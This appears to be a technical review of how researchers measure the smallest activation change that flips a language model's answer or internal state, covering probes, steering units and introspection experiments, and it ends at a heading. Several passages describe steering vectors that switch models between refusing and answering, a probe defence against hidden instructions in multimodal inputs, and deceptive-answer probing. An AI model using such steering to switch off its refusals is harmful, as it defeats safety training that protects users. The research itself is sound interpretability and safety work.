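# How Small an Intervention Flips a Language Model's Internal State or Answer

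## What is being measured

A language model given the words "The key" normally continues with "is". As it processes the text, the model computes a list of numbers for each word. If a researcher adds a long enough vector in the right direction to one of those lists, the model continues with "are" instead. The causal margin is the length of the shortest vector that causes this change, and it measures how far the model was from giving the other answer.

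In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) flipped a model's preferred verb after the phrase "The key next to the cabinets". Before the intervention, the probability of "is" was 0.51 and that of "are" was 0.06. Schiffman reflected the model's internal state at the last word to its mirror position along a single axis that tracks grammatical number. The probability of "is" fell to 0.01 and that of "are" rose to 0.75. Reflecting a point amounts to adding a vector to it, though a shorter vector might also have flipped the verb. Schiffman found an axis of the same kind in six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion).

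### The parts of the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector: 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, 5,120 in Qwen2.5. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the first model and 64 in the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the effect of layer $\ell$ as

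$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms each position separately. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Both parts add their output to what was already there. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and its value $h_\ell$ at a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Since every later layer computes from that sum, a vector added at one layer can affect everything after it.

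After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

Most experiments on hidden states use a probe, a steering vector or a patch. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from a hidden state without changing the model's computation. A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the state to push the output towards some behaviour. Researchers often average the states on sentences about a concept, such as Paris, subtract the average on neutral sentences, and add some multiple of the difference. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this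 method. A patch replaces activations with those from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The keys", save the state at the noun, and insert it into the run on "The key".

### The definition and where it comes from

Write $h$ for the activation, $F$ for the outcome of interest (here, which verb comes next) and $S$ for the set of changes that the experimenter allows. The causal margin is

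$$m(h) = \min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(h+\delta) \neq F(h).$$

If no change in $S$ alters the outcome, the margin is infinite.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, gave the same expression for image classifiers, with an image in place of $h$ and a class label as the outcome. They counted a change that lands exactly on the boundary between two classes as a flip. Without such a convention, no shortest change would exist, because any change that crosses the boundary could be made slightly smaller and still cross it.

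Researchers who study adversarial examples, images that a classifier mislabels after a change too small for people to notice, measure how far an image lies from the nearest point where the label changes. *DeepFool* (2015) begins with a classifier that computes $w^\top x + b$ and decides by the sign. The shortest change that reverses the decision is perpendicular to the boundary and has length $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|$. Deep networks have no such formula. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact distance is intractable for these networks, so experimenters use an upper bound, the length of the shortest label-changing modification that their search found. Most measured causal margins in language models are also upper bounds.

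Researchers later intervened on hidden states, at first by borrowing gradient attacks from the image literature to alter a state until a probe gave the opposite label. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) drops the probe. In its example sentence, "The key [MASK] on the table", the method follows the gradient of the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", which ties the intervention to the model's output.

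### Five choices behind one number

A causal margin means nothing until the experimenter has fixed the outcome, the unit, the allowed directions, the layer and the token position.

The outcome can be a probe's reading, the top next token or a whole written answer, and a vector that flips one may not change another. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which steers a model that answers questions about images, distinguishes two such events. A logit crossover occurs when the target word's logit exceeds the original word's. A generation flip occurs when the written answer includes the target word and no longer includes the original. On images where the two logits were already close, even random directions produced crossovers, so the paper treats the generation flip as the conservative measure.

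Units also cause confusion. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, a steering strength of 60 in a Qwen model had the same qualitative effect as a strength of 2 in a Llama model. Each was about 14 per cent of the state norm, the length of the unmodified state. Doses expressed as multiples of a steering vector are also misleading when the vectors differ in length. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared several vectors that control refusal and found that they flipped answers at nearly equal doses once all were scaled to unit length. In multiples of the original vectors, the median flipping dose on one model and one set of prompts ranged from 0.82 to 2.46, mainly because of the differences in length.

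An intervention may be limited to a single line or a subspace, or it may use the whole space. Allowing more directions never raises the minimum length needed for a flip. For a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues proved that a change in a random direction must be on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as one in the best direction. For a state of 4,096 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. A change that moves the logits only slightly can still change the prediction a lot. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final hidden state along the directions that the unembedding shrinks most. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but altered the prediction several times as much on average, because those directions carry a large share of the difference between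 the leading candidate tokens.

The clearest demonstration that layer and position matter again involves "is" and "are". In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a masked word. They pushed its hidden states to the opposite side of a small subspace encoding whether the subject was singular or plural. BERT got 8.3 per cent of verbs wrong before the intervention. At layer 8, changing every position raised the error rate to 84.6 per cent, while changing only the subject's position raised it to 42.5 per cent. In layers 10 to 12 the same procedure had no effect. When Hao and Linzen instead derived the subspace from the verb's position and intervened there, the error rate at layer 12 rose to 92.4 per cent. A test of only the subject's position at layer 12 would have missed this effect.

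A usable statement of a causal margin is therefore fairly detailed. An example is "At the last token in layer 28 of LLaMA-3.1, the shortest vector along the agreement axis that raises the logit of 'are' above that of 'is' has a length equal to x% of the state norm."

### Neither a logit gap nor a probe's confidence

The logit gap is the chosen token's score minus a rival token's score. Measuring it takes one ordinary run of the model and no intervention. At the very end of the network, it is closely tied to the causal margin. Let $g$ be the gap between "is" and "are", and let $d$ be the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. Adding $\delta$ to the vector that the matrix multiplies shifts the gap by $d^\top \delta$. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the shortest change that closes the gap has length $g/\|d\|$. If the gap is 3 and $\|d\| = 1.5$, that length is 2. A change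 at 60 degrees to the best direction must be twice as long.

For a fixed pair of words $\|d\|$ is the same on every prompt. At this point in the network, then, the gap and the unrestricted margin between those two words rank prompts identically, and measuring the second adds nothing. (If any change of the top token counts as a flip, a third token may get there first.)

At earlier layers, the gap between the top two logits doesn't by itself determine how large an intervention must be to flip the answer. The effect of a vector at layer 10 on the logits depends on all the layers above, which respond differently on different prompts. A prompt with a wide gap may flip easily if its logits change steeply with the hidden state. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which studies how compressing a model affects its answers, proves a related bound for probabilities.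 The top token changes only if the shifts in its own probability and in that of the token replacing it add up to at least the original gap between the top two probabilities. The bound doesn't determine how large a change to an early hidden state would shift the output that far.

A probe's confidence is even further removed from the model's answer, because the property it detects may play no part in producing that answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which judged statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, and ranked the features in two ways: by their alignment with a truth probe, and by how sensitive the model's own true/false margin was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists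 flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading most, by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

A vector that detects a concept correctly can even push the output away from that concept when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents such vectors in three models.

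A confident probe may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B as it wrote out its reasoning on a synthetic puzzle. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, the probe recovered that answer at chance level (18 per cent), and one token before, at 86 per cent. Just before the text mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe for the upcoming word was right 97 per cent of the time and a probe for the final answer 22 per cent, so a high reading here mostly reflected the upcoming word. This pattern is not general, because in a different model on multiple-choice questions, with a different type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming word. Han and colleagues argue that in both cases a strong reading does not establish that the model has settled on an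 answer.

### What the number is for

A small causal margin may mean that an answer is unsettled, and so perhaps wrong. This idea has some support from image classifiers. On three standard datasets, Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were, on average, significantly closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. But they also found that the average distance shrank during ordinary training while accuracy rose. Distance can therefore help identify which of a network's answers are more likely to be wrong, yet be a poor way to compare the accuracy of two networks.

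The number also tests whether a direction matters to the computation. If a short step along it flips the answer and random steps of equal length do not, the direction has a causal role, at least at that layer and position. Schiffman used flips in this way, but reflected the states fully along the agreement axis instead of taking the shortest step. The score was the chance that a plural prompt favours plural verbs more strongly than a singular prompt does. Reflection lowered it from between 0.81 and 0.93 to below 0.1 in all six models. A failure to flip is weaker evidence, and Hao and Linzen note that their method can never show that BERT does not use a linear encoding, because their procedure may miss it.

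The third use is choosing a steering strength that is large enough to change the model's behaviour but small enough to leave the rest of the text intact. To steer whole passages into grammatical error, Schiffman estimated at each step the smallest shift that would reverse the verb, and applied no shift where a verb was unlikely. *RAPTOR* (2026) similarly computes the strength that brings a linear probe's score exactly to a chosen level. It reports success in every run, which the arithmetic guarantees for a linear probe. The results of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a strength chosen this way predicts the probe's score much more reliably than the model's answer.

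## Choosing what counts as a flip

Researchers score four kinds of outcome in these experiments, which require very different amounts of computation. A probe's reading requires the least, a single dot product, but it is also the furthest from anything a user of the model would notice. The top next token takes one run of the model for every dose tried. A written answer takes a run for every token in it, and often a second model to grade the text. A self-report, in which the model answers a question about its own state, needs all of that plus control questions.

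### A probe's reading

A linear probe computes a score $s(h) = w^\top h + b$ from the hidden state and decides by its sign, so the *DeepFool* formula for a linear classifier gives the distance to its boundary. The same reasoning covers any target score $t$. Adding a vector $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$, so $\delta$ must satisfy $w^\top \delta = t - s(h)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w^\top \delta$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$ in size. Therefore

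$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{|t - s(h)|}{\|w\|}, \qquad \text{with equality for} \qquad \delta^* = \frac{t - s(h)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

The shortest vector that brings the state to the boundary has a length equal to the amount by which the score falls short of zero, divided by the norm of $w$. For example, if the score is −3 and $\|w\|$ is 0.5, that length is 6.

*RAPTOR* uses this formula to set the steering strength separately for each input. Its probes are logistic, so the score converts into a probability, and the user chooses a target probability. A target of 0.9 corresponds to a score of about 2.2, so the state in the example would need a push of length 10.4. If the state already meets the target, the strength is zero. This rule comes from an earlier method called GCAV. RAPTOR trains its probes on coordinates rescaled to equal variance, then converts the weights back to the original coordinates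 before taking the norm, because the formula would otherwise give a length in the wrong units.

The result also depends on how the experimenter trained the probe. When a straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly, ordinary logistic training can lengthen $w$ without limit, so RAPTOR adds a penalty on its length. Scaling up $w$ and $b$ together leaves the boundary in place but shortens the distance from it to the point where the probe reports 0.9. A dose defined by a target probability therefore depends partly on the penalty. The direction of $w$ also varies with the training sample. When the experimenters repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training data and refitted the probe, the median cosine similarity between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one.

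The arithmetic guarantees the flip without involving the model's later layers, so even a probe trained on random labels would flip every time. To learn anything about behaviour, the experimenter has to run the rest of the model and examine the output.

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did check the output. It protects models that accept images, video or audio from instructions that an attacker hides in the input. Its probes separate states in which the model follows the user from states in which it follows the attacker. From the second generated token onwards, the method computes the push that carries the state across the boundary and a set margin beyond it. Without a defence, the models carried out the hidden instruction in 25.1 per cent of image cases, 28.2 per cent of video cases and 12.6 per cent of audio cases. With the push, the rates fell to 4.3, 0.8 and 1.0 per cent. Behaviour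 mostly matched the probe's reading, but the formula for the push could not have predicted the remaining failures. A further check caught nearly all of them by using a probe in the late layers, which still classified the state as following the attacker after the push at the earlier layers.

### The top next token

The next outcome is the token with the highest logit at the end of the prompt. It comes directly from the model's output, needs no judge, and suits prompts that force a one-token answer. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used it throughout *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. Their prompts give two options and end with "The answer is:", and they take the top token as the answer without letting the model write further.

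Even this simple rule leaves a choice about which tokens to compare. In one experiment the researchers disturbed the activations on one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was, A or B. At low strengths Olmo3.1-32B tended to answer "neither" and its accuracy was below chance, so for this model they compared only the logits of "A" and "B". They also looked for the strongest disturbance under which each model still answered easy questions correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. For Olmo the limit on Gaussian noise (random numbers added to the activations) was a standard deviation of 0.08 when they compared only the two letters and 0.07 when they compared all tokens. For dropout, which sets a random share of the entries to zero and scales up the rest, the limits were 66 and 58 per cent. Counting differently capitalised versions of a label together barely changed the accuracy.

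The top token can also change when the probabilities barely move. If "yes" has a probability of 0.49 and "no" has 0.51, a tiny intervention reverses their order, but a model that samples its words would behave almost as before. A vector can also multiply the probability of "yes" many times and still leave "no" as the top token. The first token does not determine the rest of the answer either, since a reply can begin with "no" and later retract it.

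### A written answer

Scoring a whole answer avoids that last problem but introduces others. The simplest method is to search the text for the original and target answers. For open-ended questions, researchers usually give the text to another language model with grading instructions. If the tested model samples its words, repeated runs at the same dose can produce different answers, so the experimenter must define the threshold as the dose at which a certain fraction of answers change, such as half. Bisection can then locate that dose.

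Strong interventions often produce garbled text, so if any departure from the original answer counted as a flip, a large enough random vector would nearly always succeed. The definition should therefore name the new answer and require coherent text, and a direction that garbles the text before it produces the new answer should count as a failure. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used a judge model to sort replies, discarded those that were garbled, off-topic or hallucinated, and calculated their rates from the rest. They kept steering strengths at which at least 5 per cent of replies were usable at every layer, so a rate could in principle be based on one reply in twenty. Flip rates calculated this way should be reported with the share of replies that were usable.

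A model may also change its answer and then change it back. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They steered at every generated token, using directions from a sparse autoencoder. They set the strength for each direction so that a judge model gave the first attempt at an answer an average score of 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability and began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75 and included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

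Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 per cent the last attempt scored higher than the first. Such improvements occurred in less than 1 per cent of steered answers from each of the four smaller models. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. The judge looked for explicit phrases such as "wait, that's not right", so the restart count misses any return to the topic without such a phrase. The improvement figures include partial recoveries, because any rise in the score qualifies.

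The restart seems to be mostly a reaction to the text already written. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, against 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the same comparison. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, against about half of the steered model's. The text after the restart is harder to explain this way. Under the same steering, the model's own text after a correction improved on the baseline 2.1 times as much as a continuation from an on-topic opening of equal length. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting also raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent.

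A flip that the model later undoes should count if the study measures how close the model was to starting a different answer. If the study measures the answer a reader would take away, the experimenter should score the last attempt instead. A study can report both scores, since both come from the same text. The choice matters most near the threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the steering strength, successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated value, and stronger steering produced repetitive text instead. A search for the smallest dose that causes a flip will run many of its trials in the range where successful restarts are most common.

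### A changed answer or a changed state

Even a clean, lasting flip in the answer doesn't show what the vector did inside the model. The vector may have changed a value the model uses in later computation, or pushed the later layers towards certain words. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

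They gave the models ten worked examples of a task, such as translation from English to Spanish, but shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato". They then added a steering vector, built from the outputs of selected attention heads on correctly matched examples, at the last token of the prompt. They measured the log-probability of the full target answer minus that of an alternative. To compare the two models, they divided the average gain in this difference by the gain from a patch that replaced the last token's state at every remaining layer with the state from the correct prompt. A score of 1 means the steering vector had the same average effect as the patch, which produced the target answer on all 64 test prompts. A score of 0.8 means the vector achieved 80 per cent of the patch's gain, not that 80 per cent of answers flipped.

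The controls were other vectors scaled to the same length:

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Difference between the correct and shuffled states on the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of that difference over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
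| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did at least as well, so the intended vector's success there is weak evidence that it encodes the past tense specifically. The experiment used one task, one layer and one strength per model, so the difference between the models may not be due to their families.

The vectors were also 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical distance between the model's states on the shuffled and correct prompts. When shrunk to that distance, they scored only 0.007 and 0.017. Inserting the state from the correct prompt at that one layer did almost nothing either (0.014 and −0.015). So the length needed for a flip here is not the distance to the state in which the model would have given the answer unaided.

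A relabelling test kept the task fixed and changed which of two arbitrary labels the prompt assigned to the correct answer. A vector that represented "correct answer" should push towards whichever label the prompt made correct. The measured push had two parts, one that followed the role and one that stayed with the literal label. The role part was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so it pointed slightly away from the correct label. The label part was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3 per cent of pairs and Llama on 70.3 per cent, so both could use the mapping, but the vector's effect did not reverse when the mapping did.

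Shih and colleagues also built a case in which the state does change. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of that state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activations at the token that records the bit, without altering the written token. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits of the same dimension. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. To claim a flip in an internal state, and not only in an answer, an experimenter needs a test like this one, which varies the operation after the edit. Such a test requires a known rule, which few ordinary questions have.

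### The model's report on itself

For self-reports, a flip usually means that the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes" when someone asks whether anything has altered its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations on "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. The injection started just before the question and continued through the reply. A judge model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, said yes before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

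Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Strengths of 2 and 4, in multiples of the concept vector, worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. At low strengths the model typically detected nothing, and at high strengths the concept dominated the reply. At intermediate strengths, some replies were contradictory. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it began with a denial, used the word by accident, called this odd and changed its answer to yes. A score based on the first token would record no flip in that reply. Lindsey's criteria also exclude it, because the word appeared before the model reported an injection. Random vectors had to be as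 long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model detected any, and at that length it detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

Several groups repeated the experiment in 2026 on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma3-27B with and without the activation direction that produces refusals.

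| Study and model | Strength | Said yes | Said yes and named the concept | Said yes without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | 53.9% at layer 30 | 13.9% at layer 70 | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 31.7% at layer 30 | 12.9% at layer 30 | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B | 2 | 10.8% at layer 37 | 4.6% at layer 37 | 0% |
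| The same, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% at layer 37 | 24.1% at layer 37 | 7.3% |

(The first two rows give the best layer for each rate, averaged over strengths. The strengths are multiples of each study's own vectors and don't compare across rows.)

Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in response to any question. When Qwen3-235B answered yes but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but lack reliable access to what it is.

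One possible explanation for a "yes" is that injection simply makes a model more agreeable. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small steered models questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that a general drift towards "yes" accounted for all of the apparent detection. Lindsey found no such drift in Opus 4.1 at strength 2, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in their large models when they asked plain factual questions. But the drift returned when the control question resembled the real one. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen3-235B said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are below its rate for the real question at that setting. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to say that a different model had received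 an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces one source of this bias by injecting the concept earlier in the conversation and sampling no tokens while the steering is active. The vector is therefore no longer acting directly when the model replies.

A second explanation is that the model reports any irregularity, whatever its origin. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, on which Lindsey's result had replicated, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". A flip to "yes" in the two-option test therefore shows that the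 model's state affected its answer, but not that the model can tell an intervention on its activations from other irregularities.

Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the activations on a single sentence with dropout or Gaussian noise, which, unlike a concept, do not favour a particular word. They then asked eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters whether a perturbation had been applied. The strengths ranged from a level at which the model could not yet tell which of two sentences had been disturbed to a level at which it still answered easy questions about the text. Measured by the standard deviation of the noise, this range was 0.10 to 0.22 for Qwen3-32B and 0.003 to 0.010 for Llama3.1-8B. Because the disturbance enters at every layer, these numbers are not equivalent to the length of a single added vector.

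Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the top of the window, most models said "yes" at least 66 per cent of the time under dropout and 95.9 per cent under noise. On control questions whose correct answer was "no", the rate of "yes" answers never exceeded 17.1 per cent, so a general drift towards "yes" can't explain the result.

Olmo3.1-32B was an exception. It could pick out the disturbed sentence from a pair with high accuracy, but it rarely said yes when shown one sentence alone. Preference training, a late stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had made it less likely to say yes whenever a question had no clear answer. The Gemma result in the table is consistent with this, since removing a single direction linked to refusal raised detection about sixfold at the same strength. In Lederman and Mahowald's models,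 the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times their normal level in trials where the written reply was "no", and they fell again in the late layers. The dose at which a model starts to report a disturbance therefore depends heavily on its training to say yes or no, and can be well above the dose at which the disturbance first registers.

The wording of the answer options has a similar effect. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B which disturbance they had applied, it strongly favoured the word "dropout" and correctly answered "noise" in only 14.5 per cent of noise trials at the highest strength. When they relabelled dropout as "masking" and noise as "jitter", it identified the noise correctly in up to 86.7 per cent of noise trials.

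## Choosing the unit of size

The same intervention can look large in one unit and small in another, so which direction, layer or model seems easiest to flip can depend on the unit. In the table, $h$ and $h'$ are the model's internal states before and after the intervention, and $\delta = h' - h$. The unnormalised steering vector is $v$, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention.

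| Unit | Formula | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | $\lVert\delta\rVert$ | Directions and prompts at one layer of one model |
| Fraction of the state norm | $\lVert\delta\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ | Layers and models as well, since it allows for the scale of their states |
| Angle | $\arccos\frac{h^\top h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$ | Rotations at constant norm, in any layer or model |
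| Multiple of the raw vector | $\lVert\delta\rVert / \lVert v\rVert$ | Doses of a single vector |
| Change in the output (KL divergence) | $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$ | How much different interventions on one model disturb its predictions |

### Length and the scale of the state

Absolute lengths of intervention vectors don't compare well across layers or models, because states differ in scale between models and usually grow with depth. Each layer normalises the state before using it, so adding a vector of length 5 has far more effect on a state of length 50 than on one of length 500. Dividing the vector's length by the state's norm accounts for this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the size relative to the norm at every token, by adding a unit vector multiplied by a chosen fraction of that token's norm.

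*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses one average norm $r$ for the whole layer. Raj rescales all the steering vectors at a layer to a common length $m$, multiplies them by a coefficient $\alpha$, and reports the strength as $|\alpha| m / r$. This agrees with dividing by each state's own norm only where norms are similar. If the average is 100, a strength of 0.1 in Raj's unit adds a vector of length 10, which is 20 per cent of a state of length 50. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that norms were fairly even in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. The first token of a prompt also had unusual norms in Llama and Qwen, so including it can distort the average. A causal margin is defined for one particular state, so that state's own norm is the better denominator.

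Some researchers instead divide the size of the intervention by the distance between two concepts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that reads images and text, using differences between its mean states on emotional and neutral inputs. At the three layers it steers, the state norms averaged about 244 to 391, and the differences had lengths of 33 to 59. The paper rejects the state norm as a unit because a dose of one full norm would be about seven times as long as these differences. But this objection only rules out large fractions of the norm, since a dose of about 0.14 state norms would match the differences in length.

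*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) also measures doses against contrasts, using the median difference between its classes of clinical notes at the steered layer as the unit. Because the same median applies to all directions, the unit does not favour a concept whose own contrast is long. The paper recommends reporting how many answers changed, so that readers can recognise a dose that was too weak to have any effect.

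### Angles

Aparin and Gaintseva split a state into its norm $r$ and its direction. If $s$ is a unit vector for the concept and $u$ is the unit vector along the part of the state perpendicular to $s$, the rotated state is

$$h' = r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the chosen cosine between the new state and the concept. A rotation by an angle $\varphi$ at constant norm moves the state by $2r\sin(\varphi/2)$, so 8 degrees corresponds to 14 per cent of the state norm and 60 degrees to 100 per cent.

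Added vectors have no such fixed conversion. A vector half as long as the state turns the state by about 27 degrees if the two are perpendicular, and not at all if they are parallel. The same coefficient therefore produces different angles at different tokens.

Some methods also use "angle" for something other than the rotation of the whole state. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates only the part of the state that lies in a chosen two-dimensional plane. If that part has a tenth of the state's norm, rotating it by 180 degrees moves the state by only 20 per cent of its norm and turns the whole state by about 11 degrees. *Selective Steering* (2026) shows that the efficient implementation of Angular Steering does not keep the norm constant. For any method, an experimenter can use the states before and after the intervention to compute the whole state's angle of rotation, the norm ratio $\|h'\|/\|h\|$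 and the distance moved.

Two interventions that turn a state by the same angle can have different side effects if their norm ratios differ. In seven models, Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes given only a state's direction detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only the norm were near chance. But when they turned states far enough to reach a cosine of 0.7 with the concept, letting the norm grow by 20 per cent reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

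### How multiples of the raw vector mislead

A raw steering vector is the average of many differences between pairs of states, and its length depends on how closely those differences align. Two differences of length 10 average to a vector of length 10 if they point the same way, but only 7.1 if they are perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, while the averaged vectors varied widely in length because differences pointing in different directions partly cancel.

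*Genesis Steering* shows what this does to flip doses. It added unit vectors at one layer and then converted the doses into multiples of the raw vectors with

$$c = \frac{\alpha s}{\|v\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the nominal dose and $s$ is a scale factor, 1.360 for Tülu-3-8B and 1.140 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (The factor is needed because the nominal doses refer to an earlier layer, where the states are shorter.) The length actually added is $\alpha s$, and $c = 1$ means adding the raw vector once. Across all the vectors, the median flip doses in this unit were:

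| Model | Length of the raw vectors | Flip from refusing to answering | Flip from answering to refusing, on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 2.77 to 5.92 | 0.82 to 2.46 | 0.69 to 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.37 to 5.42 | 0.87 to 2.49 | 0.87 to 2.40 |

The false result is easiest to see in the seven vectors that each came from a single safety dataset. On Tülu-3-8B, all seven had a median flip dose of 3 on the harmless questions, which is an added length of 4.08. In multiples of the raw vectors, the doses ran from 0.69 for the longest vector to 1.44 for the shortest. The longest vector thus looks twice as efficient, although it needed the same push. (The paper scored these flips only at whole-number doses, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.)

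Length doesn't explain every entry in the table. The 0.82 entry is for a vector with a low nominal dose of 2, but that vector flipped only 1.5 per cent of the prompts that the model normally refuses. The median covers only those flipped prompts. The definition gives the other prompts an infinite margin, so including them would make the median infinite. Reports of a median flip dose should therefore also give the share of prompts that flipped.

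Raw multiples can also create a false trend across models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With raw vectors, a fixed coefficient and a fixed relative depth, the effect on the target word's probability rose steadily with model size. But the raw vector's length varied between 12 and 27 per cent of the state norm, with no clear relation to size. When the researchers used fractions of the state norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend, though the interval (−0.11 to +0.73 per doubling of size) does not rule out a moderate one. The trend was also not significant when they kept the raw units but measured the target word against a control word, so the unit was not solely responsible.

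### One position or every position

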